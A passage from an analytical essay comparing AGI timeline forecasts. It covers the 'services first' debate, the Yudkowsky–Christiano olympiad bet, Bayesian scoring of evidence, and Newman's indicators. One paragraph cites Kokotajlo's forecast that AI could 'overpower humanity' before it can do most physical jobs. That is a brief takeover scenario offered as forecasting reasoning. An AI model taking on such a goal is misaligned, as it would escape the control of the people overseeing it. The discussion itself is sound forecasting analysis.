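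| An 18-month trial instead of six months | 2030 | 2032 | 2 years | false |
| Typical specialists instead of the best, a standard AI meets in 2030 | 2029 | 2030 | 1 year | false |
| A minimum gap of five years | 2029 | 2032 | 3 years | false |

Forecasters' actual definitions differ by more than this. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people at more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet. Much of that activity is physical, so using his definition for the later milestone would make Ngo's claim much easier to satisfy.

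The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a standard for programmers that AI meets when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This standard is weaker than replacement, because AI could meet it while the engineers were still worth keeping. Suppose the engineers alone could produce 10 units of work a month, AI alone 12, and both together 40. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, but laying them off would still cut its output from 40 units to 12.

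The most important distinction is between jobs that AI can do and jobs that it has taken over. In the comments on *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from late 2023, Kokotajlo expected AI to become able first to do 99% of the tasks that people did remotely in 2023, then to overpower humanity, and then to do 99% of all 2023 tasks, including physical ones. He guessed that all three would happen in the same year and possibly the same month. He reasoned that overpowering humanity would require a general agent capable of original research, but not the robots that many ordinary jobs require. He expected AI to take longer to actually take over the jobs, because there wouldn't be enough computing power for all of them and employers wouldn't lay everyone off at once. Another commenter thought even this was too fast, because property conveyancing was already almost entirely automatable and law firms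 still employed people to do it.

In Kokotajlo's forecast, AI becomes able to provide services a few months before superintelligence arrives, but employers adopt them only afterwards. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes such a scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* places its superintelligence in early 2028 and the automation of most of the economy in about 2029.

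### Where the predictions differ

The table compares four views. The entries are simplified, and some people hold a mixture.

| View | Jobs that go first | Transfer to untrained tasks | Source of the next large gain | Time from wide automation to general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services first (Ngo, early Drexler) | those with plenty of records and quick feedback | weak, so each kind of work needs its own data | data and engineering for jobs, a new algorithm for general intelligence | several years |
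| Gradual general progress (Christiano) | those closest to what general models already do well | partial, and better with each model | many modest improvements | years at today's pace, months if progress accelerates |
| Sudden jump (Yudkowsky, Byrnes) | few before the jump, nearly all after it | weak before the jump, strong after it | for Byrnes, a new learning method | close to zero |
| AI research first (Kokotajlo, Forethought) | programming and AI research | limited until AI finds a better way to learn | AI that improves AI | about a year or less |

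All four views allow programming to be among the first jobs replaced, so AI replacing most programmers would do little to settle the dispute. AI passing the employers' trial in accountancy, law and insurance would be more informative if AI companies still relied on people to think of new methods. Ngo's view predicts this combination, and the research-first view makes it unlikely. The opposite pattern would be an AI that could invent a training method as good as the one in Epoch's test but still failed most freelance projects.

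Transfer is harder to test because companies keep their training data secret. Researchers could get around this by using work that didn't exist when developers trained the model. For example, they could give the model the first disputes under each new statute and ask experienced lawyers to compare its advice with other lawyers' advice, without knowing which was which. If the model did well only in fields where developers had already collected similar disputes, Ngo's account of data-driven automation would look right. If it did equally well in every field, a long gap would look less likely.

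### How much one observation is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change the odds between two views:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation under view A ÷ chance under view B)

As an illustration, someone might give even odds to Ngo's view and to the view that services and general superhuman AI arrive almost together. By the end of 2028, AI might pass the employers' trial in accountancy, law and insurance while the best system still loses to specialists on most of the secret tasks. If this result had a 60% chance on Ngo's view and a 20% chance on the other, seeing it would move the odds to 3 to 1, a 75% chance that Ngo is right. The chance of not seeing it would be 40% on Ngo's view and 80% on the other, so its absence would lower the chance that Ngo is right to 33%.

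By contrast, suppose that next year's best model beats this year's on most tests. If the chance of that was 95% on Ngo's view and 90% on the other, the probability that Ngo's view is right rises only from 50% to 51%, however impressive the model is.

People who agree about the strength of the evidence can still disagree afterwards if they started with different probabilities. Someone who gave Ngo's view a 10% chance before the first of these observations should raise it only to 25%. The effects of several observations can be multiplied only if the observations are independent. Three independent observations that each triple the odds would bring even odds to 27 to 1, but if a single advance in training caused all three, the second and third would add little.

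The rule also shows why "services must come first" is much easier to refute than "services will probably come first". The first claim rules out general superhuman AI arriving without an earlier period of services, so a single such arrival would refute it. Someone who gave services an 80% chance of coming first had allowed a 20% chance of that outcome. If a rival had given the same outcome 80%, its occurrence would shift the odds by a factor of four in the rival's favor, which is substantial but leaves room for bad luck. We can't repeat the history of AI to test the 80% figure directly. The best available check on "probably" is the same person's record on many smaller forecasts, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has few resolved forecasts.

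### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a forecast they disagreed about. In a September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky and others, Christiano said that Yudkowsky didn't seem to have any short-term predictions about how AI would differ from other technologies. Yudkowsky later named several things he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, including someone spending $10 trillion to train one model and the world economy doubling within four years. But Christiano also didn't expect a $10 trillion model before the main dangers of AI had arrived. He was willing to bet on economic growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the world was about to end.

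They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded the terms in early 2022. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win gold, under its time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's recorded odds were below 8% and Yudkowsky's were above 16%. Christiano later treated the figures as exactly 8% and 16% to work out how much credit each would get:

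if an AI wins gold: log₂(16/8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

if no AI wins gold: log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

Yudkowsky won the bet when OpenAI and Google achieved gold-medal results in July 2025. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI as saying its model followed the human contestants' rules, without tools or internet access. A prediction market on the bet resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

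The outcome of Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet depended on its exact terms. They based it on the IMO Grand Challenge, a public competition that required developers to release their AI before the contest. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and predicted only that the technical ability would exist. OpenAI's model wouldn't have counted under the original rule because it was an unreleased experiment. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and he seems to have been narrowly right to doubt it. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system solved the sixth problem, which hardly any contestants managed. But by Christiano's rule the third problem counted as the hardest that year, because it was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra. In 2025, neither company's model solved the sixth problem.

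Christiano had said beforehand that if he lost, his chance of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his chance of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%. The second change multiplies the odds by about 2.3, close to the factor of two in the bet. But he also said he wouldn't learn much from a gold medal about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving. He expected to learn little about extrapolating trends either, because there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He and Yudkowsky were already optimistic about similar methods.

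Even Yudkowsky had thought gold unlikely, so his win was only one bit of evidence for his view. Many onlookers had thought it more likely than he did. Soon after the prediction market opened, one trader bet its estimate down from 58% to 40%, which was still well above either man's odds. By the time the market resolved, a commenter had "lost track" of the models of AI behind the disagreement. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a similar bet with Michael Vassar, who asked how winning such bets could make people change their minds.

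The bet also didn't specify what kind of system would win, which matters most for the order of arrival. A former olympiad silver medallist commented in 2022 that a set of dedicated programs might score 35 points on a paper like the one from 2015 without coming close to solving its hardest problem. General models scored exactly 35 points in 2025. If dedicated programs had scored this instead, the bet would have had the same result, but Drexler's expectation of separate specialised services would have looked much better. A bet on which kind of system would win gold first would have been more informative.

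### Whether stage four has happened

In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in six stages and asked the others how each stage would change their minds. The scenario was a thought experiment, in which events happen about a year earlier than in his own median forecast. In stage four, which he dated to the third quarter of 2025, a company continually trains its model on customers' tasks, millions of people treat it as a coworker and give it their passwords, and AI researchers are already about twice as productive. Superintelligence arrives a year later, in stage six.

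In 2026 Kokotajlo wrote that the world was roughly at stage four, a few months late, except that AI still lacked true continual learning. A commenter replied that if so, Kokotajlo should now put the chance of AGI within about two and a half years at 90%, Cotra at 75% and Erdil at 30%, but all three seemed to have lower estimates. The commenter also doubted that training on customers' tasks explained much of the recent progress. People who wrote code treated AI as a coworker, but it wasn't clear that anyone else did.

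Erdil couldn't remember how he had understood stage four. He didn't now see a 30% chance of superintelligence in the next few years, so he thought he must have had something more impressive in mind. He placed the world at around the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in 2023. To justify the update he had promised, from 6% to 30%, it would have had to be at the 90th or above. By Bayes' rule, that update needed evidence almost seven times as likely if superintelligence was near as if it wasn't:

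(0.30 / 0.70) ÷ (0.06 / 0.94) ≈ 6.7

Erdil may well be right about what he meant, but he inferred it from what he believes now. If forecasters can do that, they will never have to change their minds in response to a scenario. Kokotajlo had similar freedom in deciding that stage four had arrived. Another participant suggested stretching all the dates by 70%, which would put stage four at the end of 2026 and superintelligence in the middle of 2028. An outside judge and a few measurable conditions, such as the share of office workers who give an AI their passwords, would have prevented most of this argument.

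An earlier disagreement, from January 2025, was more useful because Cotra explained exactly where she and Kokotajlo differed. AI agents had improved on programming tests almost twice as fast as she expected, but nobody had produced an assistant that could book flights and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it. She said she would have agreed with Kokotajlo's dates if such an assistant had also arrived. Kokotajlo gave its absence little weight because he had expected useful assistants only a year or two before superintelligence. This is close to the disagreement about whether services come first, since someone who expects limited but useful products long before general superhuman AI should take their absence as a sign that superhuman AI is far off. Erdil changed his median for the complete automation of remote jobs from 40 years away to 30.

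Kokotajlo and Erdil later found a much better question over dinner. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who has many ideas for machine learning experiments but doesn't write code. They asked when AI assistants could replace the engineers he would need, while he still designed the experiments and interpreted the results. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't within 15. The question is about one person and one kind of work, with a clear division of labour, and the two answers are far apart. AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research projects in 2026, so Kokotajlo seems likely to be right.

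### Newman's indicators after two years

Newman wrote a slow and a fast scenario and looked for public signs that would tell them apart. In the slow one, AI has had no earth-shaking effect by 2035. If the world was on the fast path, he expected major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on "more or less all of them in 2026".

Some of these signs have clearly appeared. Newman wanted to see reasoning models reach superhuman scores on tests such as FrontierMath, and they have. He also wanted to see people use AI for longer and longer tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI can often complete enormous software engineering projects if the results are easy to check, although the tasks it can do with 90% reliability are probably much shorter.

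Another sign was a larger model that improved on many fronts at once, preferably by the end of 2025. Developers trained models much bigger than GPT-4 that year, but Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Time horizons on METR's tests hadn't reached the eight hours that very fast progress might have brought that year, and the post concluded that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the following February, so a delay of some months had looked like evidence for a much slower path.

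Progress on several other signs is partial. Newman expected AI on the fast path to handle work without clear right answers, make fewer silly mistakes, resist attempts to trick it, and fit into a workplace as a new employee would. AI now completes 41% of the Remote Labor Index projects, but Epoch's researchers would have rejected or returned everything it did for them. A quarter of American businesses use AI, but they may be adapting their work to it rather than the other way round. Newman also looked for geometric growth in spending on data centres. Goldman Sachs attributes extra construction jobs to data centres, which is consistent with continued growth in spending, but we can't work out the rate of growth from those jobs.

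Breakthroughs are the hardest observations to score. Newman thought that reaching AGI within three or four years would require at least one breakthrough a year on the scale of reasoning models, probably including continuous learning and access to "knowledge in the world", such as notes and to-do lists that an AI writes and revises as it works. Models now use such notes fairly well, as their results on ARC-AGI-3 show, but mostly because of better memory engineering. His example of continuous learning was an AI that gets better at selling a product over 500 sales pitches, and no public model clearly learns that way.

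Newman considered the speed-up of AI research the most important sign but doubted that outsiders would be able to see it. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast as before. But that is also consistent with Newman's slow scenario, in which AI makes researchers about twice as productive. His scenarios differ in whether the speed-up keeps growing.

AI has so far done better than his slow scenario but fallen short of "more or less all". Most of the signs also concern how soon AGI will come, so they would look much the same whether or not services came first. The exceptions are work without clear answers and the ability to fit in like a new employee. Ngo's view would gain support if AI managed both in one profession at a time, but managing both in nearly every profession at once would count against it.

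Public opinion has been a poor guide to these questions. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how enthusiasm for early AGI dates spread through the field after the first reasoning models, gave way to scepticism in the second half of 2025, and returned in early 2026. Over the same period, AI kept getting a bit more useful every month.

### Forecasts that can still fail

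In late November 2026, Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, made predictions for 2027 on Patel's podcast. Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. In the conversation, Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, but might take until 2028 or 2029. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online video game shop, and to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

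Kokotajlo presumably expects AI to manage the games too, so success there would hardly favour either view. Automated AI research is a better test. Suppose Kokotajlo gives it a 55% chance of happening in 2027 and Erdil gives it 10%. The 10% is a guess, because Erdil gave a figure only for a runaway improvement in software over three years. On these numbers, automation of AI research in 2027 would multiply the odds in favour of Kokotajlo's view by 5.5, and its absence would double the odds in favour of Erdil's.

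The Steam forecast is useful because an AI that can beat games released after its training has skills that transfer well to unfamiliar tasks. If such an AI still failed the employers' trial in most occupations, that would suggest that general ability was developing faster than job skills, which would make a long period of services less likely.

Christiano gave Patel a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. That year ends in November 2027, and the outcome will test his forecast unless developers pause for a long time. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI meeting the AI Futures Project's programming standard from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. At that pace, superintelligence would arrive between the middle of 2028 and the spring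 of 2029 instead of in early 2028. The absence of AGI in 2027 wouldn't refute Kokotajlo and colleagues, who have explained that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published the scenario, but that their medians were somewhat later. Newman had a hard time imagining AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs.

These forecasts are mostly about dates, but some of them limit what the forecasters can consistently believe about the order. AI can't yet replace most skilled workers, so if Ngo's claim requires a gap of at least three years, the arrival of general superhuman AI before December 2029 would make it false. Kokotajlo thinks such AI is more likely than not before 2029, so to be consistent he must give the three-year version of the claim a probability below 50%. Erdil's figure is about 20%, so he can give it a probability as high as 80%.
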